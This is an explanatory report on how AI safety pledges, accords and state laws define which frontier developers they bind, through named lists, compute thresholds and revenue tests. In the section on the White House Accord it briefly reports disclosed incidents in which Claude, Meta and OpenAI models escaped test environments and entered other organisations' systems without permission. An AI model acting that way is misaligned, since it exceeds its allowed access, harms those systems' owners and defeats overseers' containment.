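# Who Counts as a Key Actor: How AI Coordination Schemes Decide Which Developers They Bind

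## What "all key actors" means and who builds frontier AI

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model, released eight days earlier. The institute wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors" (reprinted in EMSNow, *Open Letter from Technologists with Plea to Pause AI Training*), but it did not name those actors. It also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange a pause quickly. A year later, Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, put the number of signatories at more than 30,000, but no pause had followed.

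Anyone who wants AI developers to slow down together, or to accept the same safety duties, has to answer the question the institute left open. Governments, companies and campaigners have produced pledges, laws, export rules and draft treaties, and each needs a rule for whom it binds. A scheme's coverage is the set of states, organisations, models or activities that its obligations apply to. A key actor is a developer or state whose absence would defeat the scheme's purpose, and people disagree about which ones qualify. Most of the argument concerns frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest capability of their time, though each law defines the term in its own way.

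Nine days after the letter, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) clarified that the call was for "a very small pool of actors who possess this capability". The institute's staff wrote that most researchers accept the total computation in a training run as a good proxy for how powerful the model will be, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold, but they gave no number. They replied to the objection that other countries would use the pause to catch up by saying that six months was too short.

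By July 2025, ten organisations, including OpenAI, had built models at or above the level of the original GPT-4. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, combines benchmark results into a single capabilities index, on which the original GPT-4 scores about 126. Anthropic was the first other organisation to pass that score, with Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024, more than eleven months after GPT-4. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, Meta in July, Alibaba in September, Mistral in November, xAI and Microsoft in December, DeepSeek in January 2025 and Moonshot in July 2025. GPT-4's score has a wide margin of error, roughly 115 to 133, which makes the order of the early arrivals uncertain but doesn't cast doubt on the overall growth.

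So the staff's reply about catching up was reasonable for 2023. It would be harder to give now that the best Chinese model trails the leader by about three months on the measure used in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). However, a developer that is catching up may slow down once it has nothing new to copy.

### Where a scheme can place its duties

Duties can fall on a state, on an organisation, or on a model or activity, and the choice largely decides who slips through.

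Under a treaty, the obligations fall on governments. A state that accepts the treaty becomes a party and must pass laws or give orders to bind the companies on its soil. A treaty is the most direct way to bind government laboratories, including military ones, which company pledges don't cover. It doesn't bind companies in a non-party, a state that has not accepted the treaty, and a company that dislikes the rules may be able to move to one.

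Pledges place duties on organisations, as do many laws, which classify a company as a covered developer. The duties can then extend to everything the organisation does, including models it has not yet planned. Organisations are hard to list, however. The July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies' safety practices, lists xAI, while MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* calls the same company SpaceXAI. A pledge needs a successor clause to remain in force after that sort of change, and it does not cover companies founded later unless they sign it too.

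Duties can also attach to a model, or to an activity such as a large training run, no matter who carries it out. A new entrant, a developer that reaches the frontier after the rules are in place, is then covered from its first large run without anyone amending a list, but someone has to measure the run. Open-weight models add a further difficulty because once a developer publishes a model's trained parameters, anyone can run and alter a copy, and the developer can't control what they do with it.

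Within a few lines of its 2023 letter, the institute addressed organisations ("all AI labs"), objected to an activity (training systems beyond GPT-4), and turned to states as the fallback.

Coordination schemes decide which developers they bind in six main ways. The simplest is a list of names, which is unambiguous but goes out of date when a new developer appears. A training compute threshold covers any model trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations, such as 10^26. A company size threshold, usually based on annual revenue, exempts start-ups and universities but misses a small firm with a very strong model. A capability test covers models that can do a specified harmful thing in an evaluation. It addresses the danger most directly, but regulators and companies have to agree on the evaluation. A place-of-business test covers companies with offices or customers in a given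 jurisdiction. Finally, a government can control who may buy the advanced processors that large training runs need, which influences who can become a frontier developer.

### When one absentee matters

Leaving out one participant can be a minor problem or can make a coordination scheme fail, depending on how the participants' efforts combine. The economist Scott Barrett sorts global public goods on this basis in the opening chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). A public good benefits everyone, including those who did nothing to produce it, so participants are tempted to free-ride, gaining from others' restraint without accepting any themselves.

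For some goods, the result is the sum of what each country contributes, x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ. Suppose ten countries each emit 10 units of greenhouse gas and agree to cut 5 apiece. If one stays out, the total cut drops from 50 units to 45, which is still most of what the ten wanted. If factories then move to that country and raise its emissions from 10 units to 15, the net cut falls to 40. This effect is called leakage, in which the restricted activity continues or grows among those a scheme does not cover.

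For weakest-link goods, the result is the smallest contribution, min(x₁, …, xₙ). In disease eradication, for example, if nine countries vaccinate everyone and the tenth vaccinates nobody, the virus survives in the tenth and can return to all the others. For single-best-effort goods, only the largest contribution matters, as when one country builds a missile that can push an asteroid off course. Barrett gives mutual restraint, agreement on what states ought not to do, its own chapter. A pause in AI training is an agreement of that sort, but how much an absentee matters still depends on the danger.

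Some harms of AI grow with use, as emissions do, including the discrimination, misinformation, damage to jobs and environmental harm that the institute's 2023 answers mention. Safeguards at the companies with the most users would remove most of this harm, and a careless company with few users would add only a little back. Partial participation also reduces competitive pressure. The institute's staff believed that laboratory leaders would like a pause but felt pushed to keep going, so each rival that stops makes stopping easier for the rest.

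Deliberate misuse is the usual candidate for the weakest-link class, because an attacker needs only one capable, poorly guarded model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a report from October 2026 in which GLM 5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for on the order of $1,000. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but had not yet shipped them to users. Safeguards that Anthropic or OpenAI build into their own models do not stop an attacker who uses another developer's model.

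People who fear that a developer will lose control of a superhuman system tend to treat that danger as a weakest-link problem too, since the harm would reach everyone, whoever built the system. In 2023 the institute wanted restraint only from the largest efforts, which makes sense if nobody else can reach the dangerous level while the pause lasts. On that reading, safety still depends on the least restrained developer, but only among those capable of causing the harm, and that group grows as more developers become capable.

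This sorting is not settled, and much of the disagreement is about whether danger begins at a fixed level of capability or depends on the gap between attackers and defenders. If a fixed level matters, safety depends on every developer who reaches it, however late, so coverage has to keep widening. If the gap matters, a model some months behind the best is less of a worry, because defenders already have something stronger, and the leaders' best effort protects everybody. The Firefox result counts against assuming that a stronger model is enough to protect people, since those attacks worked after a fix was written but before it reached people's computers.

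Policy has not resolved the matter either. In the September edition of Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the company's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, writes that Washington debated a ban on open weights over the summer and decided against it. That decision fits either view. An American ban would have left Chinese models on the internet for anyone to download.

### The developers in December 2026

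Two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, lead the field. According to a Chinese technology report, IT之家's *全球最强AI模型* (2026), Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 10 November. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 followed a week later. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested the new models on 206 difficult professional tasks, from chip design to law. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 19.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 16.4%, while Google's best entry, Gemini 4 Carbon, came fifth with 10.9%. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 also top Epoch AI's index, but in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that neither met the standard Epoch sets for its own employees.

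The table gives each developer's newest model that has a public name and date. All dates are in 2026 unless marked.

| Developer | Country | Newest model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, 10 November | No |
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November | Only for older, smaller models (gpt-oss-120b, August 2025) |
| Google DeepMind | United States and United Kingdom | Gemini 4 Neon, 19 November | Only for the smaller Gemma models |
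| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | United States | Grok 4.7, 21 September | Only for older models (Grok 2.5, August 2025) |
| Meta | United States | Muse Wonder, by late October | For the small Muse Glimmer, 10 August |
| Amazon | United States | Ergo, 1 December | Yes |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 23 October | Yes, from 4 November |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen4-Max, 16 November | For most earlier Qwen models |
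| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 10 September | Yes |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.4, 23 November | For GLM-5.3, August |
| Xiaomi | China | MiMo-V2.6-Pro, 22 September | Yes |
| Tencent | China | Hy4 preview, 28 August | Yes |
| Mistral AI | France | Mistral Large 4 Preview, 7 October | For several earlier models |
| MBUZAI, a university | United Arab Emirates | K2 Horizon, 3 September | Yes |
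| Swiss AI Initiative | Switzerland | Apertus 1.5, 24 July | Yes |

SpaceX, the rocket company, is in the table because it now sells the Grok models that xAI started. Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, reported that SpaceX launched the September version.

Below the top, the ranking changes month by month. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that when Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, the model scored above OpenAI's seven-week-old GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 less than four weeks later. The field is much smaller outside the United States and China. The speaker in Conffab's talk *State of the AI Model Landscape* named France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates as the other notable contributors.

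Leading American developers other than Amazon generally keep their model weights private, while Chinese companies publish many of their strongest models. Companies have reasons besides generosity to publish. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) argues that open weights let other companies run the model on their own machines and so spread it further than Moonshot could. In a post that Krywko quotes, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, warned that a world of dominant open models could become "full AI communism".

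Few of the developers in the table belong to a state. The Swiss AI Initiative effectively does, since two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre run it. MBUZAI is a government-backed university in Abu Dhabi. The leading American and Chinese developers are companies, but they have governments as customers or, allegedly, closer ties to them. The Future of Life Institute notes American allegations that leading Chinese firms have military ties, which Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai deny. It also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually dropped earlier bans on military use between 2024 and 2026 and now seek defence partnerships, as xAI and Mistral already did. A secret government programme would not appear in any of these rankings, because it would not publish its models or enter them in benchmarks.

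How many of these developers are key actors depends on the measure used. On the GDPx tasks, the number is close to two. Mozilla's ranking for 1 September has four closed models at the top and four open ones right behind them, which would suggest a longer list. The institute's July index covers nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. It leaves out Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon and Moonshot. Timing can explain Amazon's absence, because Ergo came out five months later. Moonshot's absence is harder to explain, because in Epoch AI's data to December 2025 its Kimi K2 Thinking already scored ten points above the best model from Mistral, which made the list.

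## The White House Accord and the Seoul commitments, which bind the companies that sign

The best-known current list of names comes from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and representatives of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. *AISN #83*, an issue of the AI Safety Newsletter, notes that the accord concerns AI in general despite its title (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Trump prefers the term "super intelligence", and on the day of the signing he ordered federal agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence".

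### What the six companies promised

The White House Accord is a one-page text headed "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", with the signatures on a separate page. It describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models. The Free Press Journal's *President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* quotes most of it.

Each company must monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release, with particular attention to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It must also make sure its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that problems get fixed. An outside auditor or evaluator then independently assesses the same controls, and a committee of independent board members oversees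 the whole process and receives all the reports.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, connects the line about hacking to recent disclosures by three signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents in which models got out of their test environments.

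None of this has legal force. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The signatories agreed to meet regularly to work out standards, and accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. The text contains no penalties, so a company that broke its word would face legal trouble only indirectly. For instance, advertising an audit that never took place could violate American trade law, which forbids companies to deceive consumers.

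The text also had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published a timetable after its AI task force met the six companies. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical safety controls. Each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee by then.

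These dates make the accord easier to check than it was in September, but most are deadlines for setting things up. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. A company could meet every deadline before its auditor had examined a single model. Each company also hires its own auditor, whereas some 2026 proposals for pacing AI would place evaluators inside the companies.

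### How six companies came to be on the list

The idea for the accord came from Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) combines reports by Semafor and Politico on its origins. In the week before the signing, Zuckerberg sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and the accord grew out of their conversation. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, and circulated a draft before Trump's lunch for technology executives on 29 September. Huang helped gather support among the guests.

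The White House chose the lunch guests, one guest wrote most of the terms, and each of the others decided whether to accept them. Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone used a test of model capability or computing power. The guests came from firms that are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. That spending is a rough guide to who can build frontier models, though it also favours companies that mainly rent out computers.

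Notably, Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, attended the lunch. Both companies had signed earlier pledges, so a general reluctance to make promises doesn't explain their absence. Microsoft has since joined Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia in signing the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for responsible AI development that followed a meeting called by King Charles III. LaCasse reported that agreement in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, a day after the White House published its timetable.

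Amazon had not signed the accord when it released Ergo, which Raschka ranks as the best American open-weight model, so it had made no promise under the accord to let an outsider audit the model.

It is unclear whether Amazon could still join the accord. Zuckerberg told reporters that it was "a start" and one "that the whole industry could come to", which suggests that the signatories would welcome more companies. But Mascellino, who describes the layers, the regular meetings and the possible legislation, mentions no procedure for admitting a new member. The December timetable covers the same six companies as the September text, except that SpaceX has replaced xAI. The White House evidently treats the promise as having passed to xAI's new owner.

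Chinese developers were never candidates to sign the accord. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that the president turned down cooperation with China despite progress at his summit with Xi. Every signatory is American, so Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai have no duties under the accord.

Nvidia stands out on the list because it is best known for the processors that other companies use to train their models. It also trains its own models, the open-weight Nemotron family. The four layers apply to it only as a developer, since none of them concerns who may buy chips.

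The accord would have reached developers that never signed it, including ones that don't exist yet, if Nvidia had promised to sell large numbers of processors only to companies that hire a safety auditor. Few organisations can train a frontier model without buying or renting such chips. Google is an exception because it designs its own, but it signed anyway. Nvidia had little reason to offer this, since it earns more when more companies train large models, and Huang had helped shape the text. Nvidia's signature has some value because a supplier to most of the industry has publicly endorsed outside audits, but the accord would cover the other five companies equally well without it.

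### Seoul's longer list

Governments invited a wider range of companies to join two earlier lists. In July 2023 the White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September, including Nvidia, IBM, Cohere and Stability AI, and Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen.

Researchers later scored the sixteen companies on what they had done to meet the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The top six were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, and companies that had signed earlier tended to score higher. Later signatories may be less committed, but Apple had also had less time than the others, and some of the commitments mattered less to it because it was hardly a frontier developer.

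The second list is international. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each company promised to publish, before the next summit in February 2025 in Paris, a safety framework explaining how it would handle severe risks. The framework had to include thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable. If a company could not keep a model's risks below those thresholds, it promised not to develop or deploy the model.

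METR, a group that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in 2025. All twelve had signed at Seoul or joined later.

| Country | Published a framework | Had not published one |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Magic*, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia*, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Inflection AI |
| South Korea | Naver | Samsung Electronics |
| United Arab Emirates | G42 | Technology Innovation Institute |
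| Canada | Cohere | |
| France | | Mistral AI |
| China | | Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), 01.AI*, MiniMax* |

*Joined after the summit.

The Seoul commitments got American, Chinese and Emirati developers to accept the same text, which the White House accord doesn't attempt. The Chinese signatories then failed to produce the one document that outsiders could check. Mistral, the European Union's leading developer, also failed to produce it and is therefore in the right-hand column.

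All six signatories of the accord are in the left-hand column, so the accord brought in no company that the Seoul commitments did not already cover. Unlike the Seoul text, it obliges companies to hire an auditor by a fixed date and to set up a board committee. But none of the accord's four layers requires a company to stop training a model that it cannot make safe.

The Seoul promise to stop has lost force in any case. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own as they approached a danger line. The best grade for safety frameworks among its nine companies was a B-, and two companies failed.

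### Promises made in China and India

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent did not sign the Seoul commitments, but they did sign domestic ones. In December 2024 China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance published safety commitments that seventeen companies had accepted, including those three as well as Baidu, Huawei and Zhipu. The companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them, and be open about what the models can and cannot do.

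A research institute under China's industry ministry runs the alliance's secretariat, so the commitments may not be entirely voluntary. Companies may find them harder to refuse than Microsoft did at the White House, and perhaps harder to ignore afterwards. However, it is difficult to tell from outside China whether the companies have kept these promises.

The Chinese commitments and the accord together cover far more of the field than either does alone, but they are promises to two different governments. Neither gives an American company the right to find out whether DeepSeek tests its models.

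The summit in India in February 2026 did little to connect the two. Companies there pledged to share data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages, neither of which restrains frontier development. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, spoke against global governance of AI, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

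### What an invited list can and cannot do

The accord's clearest advantage is speed. It went from a dinner conversation to a signed text in about a week, without a vote in any legislature. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised this way of working with companies instead of regulating them. Outside the administration, Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called the framework a positive step in many ways but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

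A list also makes checking simple, since on 1 January 2027 a journalist can ask six named companies who their auditors are.

The problem with such a list is that it includes only companies willing to accept its terms, and in this case one of them wrote the terms. All six had already published safety frameworks, so the accord's first layer required little new from them. A stricter text might have changed more behaviour, but fewer companies would probably have signed, and two of those at the lunch did not sign even on these terms.

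Companies that are not invited to sign may also not know the rules. In August 2026, two months after Trump signed an executive order on AI oversight, the government and the leading developers agreed on a voluntary framework for frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller laboratories were unhappy because the government had not published the rules. Without them, a small company that expects to reach the frontier next year cannot prepare to comply.

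Lists also go out of date, though the Seoul one has held up better than one might expect. Ten organisations had reached the original GPT-4's level by July 2025. Only three of them had done so when companies signed at Seoul, but seven were on the list, with Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot missing. The organisers managed this by inviting widely, and thirteen of the twenty signatories had not reached that level by July 2025. One of the thirteen, Inflection, had lost its chief executive and most of its staff to Microsoft two months before the summit. The accord's list is shorter and newer, but it includes only five of the ten, leaving out Microsoft and Mistral as well as the three Chinese companies.

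How much those absences matter depends on the harm. An accord that covers ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta's assistants addresses a large share of the harm that grows with use. It does much less against deliberate misuse, because people can download capable models from outside the accord for free.

The absences also affect the companies that did sign. The Future of Life Institute found that some of the four companies that had weakened their pause pledges now make those pledges conditional on what competitors do. Such a pledge depends on companies that never signed, so if Moonshot or Amazon catches up, a signatory can cite that as its reason not to pause.

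## American laws and orders that test computing power, revenue and capability

The White House accord binds six companies because they agreed to it. A law can also bind a company that would have refused, but legislators have to define that company in terms that still fit after the field has changed. California, New York and Illinois have each passed such a law, and federal versions are circulating. Depending on the text, the test is the computing power behind a model, the company's revenue or its research budget. A presidential order of June 2026 instead uses a secret measurement of how well a model can hack.

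### Two lines in California's law

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI laws, reproduces the text, which sets one threshold for models and another for companies.

Under the act, a frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. 30,000 Nvidia H100 processors running at 40% of their peak speed would take about three months to perform that many. A foundation model must be trained on broad data, have a general purpose and be adaptable to many tasks, so the act does not cover a specialised weather model of any size.

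A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model, or has started training one and intends to pass the computing power threshold. A new developer therefore qualifies when it starts its first training run of that size.

The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change the developer makes. Developers usually begin with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text, and then use reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. If a company spends 7 × 10^25 operations on pretraining and 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 exceeds the threshold, although neither stage does on its own.

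The definition doesn't mention the operations used to train a different model whose outputs served as training data. A developer can therefore use distillation to transfer much of a large model's ability to a smaller one, and only the smaller model's own training counts.

Companies that adapt somebody else's model also seem to fall outside the definition. A frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to meet the test, and a firm that downloads an open-weight model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and adds 10^24 of its own has not done so. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have treated a covered model as a new one after 3 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning.

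A frontier developer is classed as large if its gross revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. This includes the revenue of its affiliates, meaning anyone that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under the same control. Google DeepMind's total therefore includes the revenue of its parent company, Alphabet, and a new frontier developer controlled by a conglomerate with enough revenue is large from its first day. An independent laboratory that has raised $5 billion from investors but has no revenue stays in the lower tier, however large its models are.

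Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a frontier model, covering matters such as intended uses and restrictions. It must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It may not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a risk that a single incident of certain kinds will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property. It also may not punish safety staff for reporting such dangers.

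A large frontier developer must also write, publish and follow a safety framework, and justify any material change to it within 30 days. Its transparency reports must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, it must send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its frontier models internally.

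These are mainly duties to disclose. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the bill sets no particular standard for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. Fines go up to $1 million per violation, but the clause on fines covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller company above 10^26 operations can break its reporting duties without being fined under it.

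### Universities, governments and foreign companies

New York's original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act tested how much a developer spent on computing power, with thresholds of $5 million for a single model and $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). A comparison on the legal site JD Supra notes that the Act also explicitly covered distilled models. Amendments then replaced the spending test with California's revenue test.

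The amending bill, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats California's definition of a frontier model almost word for word and has no clause on distillation. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. New York is stricter in some ways. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and repeat violations carry fines of up to $3 million. A large frontier developer must also file a statement about its ownership and contacts before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, and pay a share of enforcement costs.

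New York exempts accredited colleges doing academic research, while California has no such exemption, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The exemption covers only colleges in New York, so it would not apply to MBUZAI in Abu Dhabi if that university trained a model large enough to fall under the law. The difference hardly matters at present, because few universities could afford a training run of 10^26 operations.

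Government laboratories are another gap in coverage. New York defines a "person" as an individual, a company or another nongovernmental body, which leaves out state labs. Both New York's and California's laws exclude lawful federal government activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk, and California's does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract.

As written, the California and New York laws do not exempt developers based abroad. California's definitions include no location test, and New York's law covers models that someone develops, deploys or operates even partly in the state. If a New York company runs a downloaded Chinese model on its own computers, the model is arguably operating there. Enforcement could be difficult, because the attorney general would have to sue for the penalty, and a company with no offices, customers or assets in the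 United States could ignore the judgment.

The newest of the three laws is Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, groups it with the other two as a law about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. SB 315 also requires an annual independent audit of large frontier developers from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The accord's signatories are supposed to hire auditors at least a year earlier, but nobody can fine them if the auditors do nothing.

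### Why legislators count operations

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was the first American rule to use a compute threshold, also 10^26 operations, and President Trump revoked it on taking office in 2025. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in a law and technology journal, explains why the idea appealed to governments. More training compute generally produces a more capable model. A developer has to plan its computing budget before a run begins, so it knows in advance whether a rule will apply. A number of operations is easier to argue about in court than a word like "dangerous". And because a run near the threshold costs many millions of dollars, the test does not affect most small companies and academics.

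The article also gives the main weaknesses. A model's average error on text falls fairly smoothly as training compute increases, but compute predicts practical abilities much less well. The GPT-3 models, for instance, were close to useless at arithmetic until training reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, when performance jumped. Some researchers think such jumps come from how tests are scored, though whether a model gets the answer right may still be what matters.

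A larger difficulty is that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to reach a given ability. The article cites research that these improvements are equivalent to doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, an ability that took 10^26 operations when SB 53 became law would take about 3.4 × 10^25 in December 2026, fourteen months later. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) puts the gain at about sixfold a year, which would reduce the figure to 1.2 × 10^25. On either estimate, the law now misses models as strong as those it was meant to cover in 2025.

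For this reason the article treats a threshold as a first filter that triggers closer examination and needs regular updating. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year afterwards, whether to change the definitions so that they still describe the frontier. The legislature would have to pass a new law to make any change.

### A Claude model below the line

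The first of those reviews is due weeks after a directly relevant disclosure by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December, reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic has since clarified that its figure includes reinforcement learning. The clarification matters because California also counts reinforcement learning.

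Anthropic is still a large frontier developer. Its revenue is far above $500 million, and "most" implies that at least one of its models crossed the 10^26 threshold. In a reply to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov thinks the largest models, Mythos and Fable, probably did. The definition covers anyone who "has trained" a frontier model, with no time limit, so Anthropic would still qualify even if all its future models fell below the threshold.

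However, nearly all the duties concern the company's frontier models, and a Claude model below the threshold isn't a frontier model. The table compares such a model with a Claude model above the threshold and with the best model of a rival that has never trained one above it.

| Duty under SB 53 | Claude model above 10^26 | Claude model below 10^26 | Rival that has never crossed 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
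| Safety framework must apply to the model | Yes | No | No |
| Transparency report at release | Yes | No | No |
| Report of a critical safety incident within 15 days | Yes | Encouraged, not required | No |
| Regular summary of risks from internal use | Yes | No | No |
| Ban on misleading statements about the model's catastrophic risk | Yes | No | No |
| Special protection for safety staff who report a catastrophic danger | Yes | Yes | No |

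The last row differs because SB 53's whistleblower rules use a wider definition that covers catastrophic risk from any foundation model, although they bind only frontier developers. The act protects an Anthropic safety engineer who warns the attorney general about a smaller Claude model. The same engineer at the rival would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

SB 53 would require nothing of the rival even if it had $20 billion in revenue and a model as strong as Anthropic's best. Revenue only moves a company from the law's lower tier to its upper one, and the rival is in neither. The result is the same under New York's law because the definitions match.

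The rival may also be hard to identify. Laboratories generally keep training compute secret, so outsiders have to infer it from prices, hardware and performance. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models started with about 3 × 10^26 operations. After the disclosure he concluded that several of them had probably stayed below 10^26. If a careful observer can misjudge whether a model crossed the threshold, a state attorney general may also struggle to tell who should have been reporting.

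IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, thinks a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone may miss some strong models and that it left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside regulation. Anthropic supported SB 53 with 10^26 as a starting point, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for the models of large developers, the figure the European Union already uses. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most, because he believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors and so has more strong models between the two thresholds.

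Lowering a computing-power threshold restores coverage only for a time, because algorithms keep improving. If they become six times more efficient each year, a tenfold cut in the threshold offsets about fifteen months of improvement.

### What Kaplan would measure

Kaplan was answering a proposal from OpenAI. In November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and promise not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Pretraining loss is a model's average error in predicting text before reinforcement learning begins. Unlike a count of operations, it falls when algorithms improve. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commenter from METR who called it "directionally much better than just compute" for that reason.

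Kaplan welcomed the idea but had three objections, which 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, goes through.

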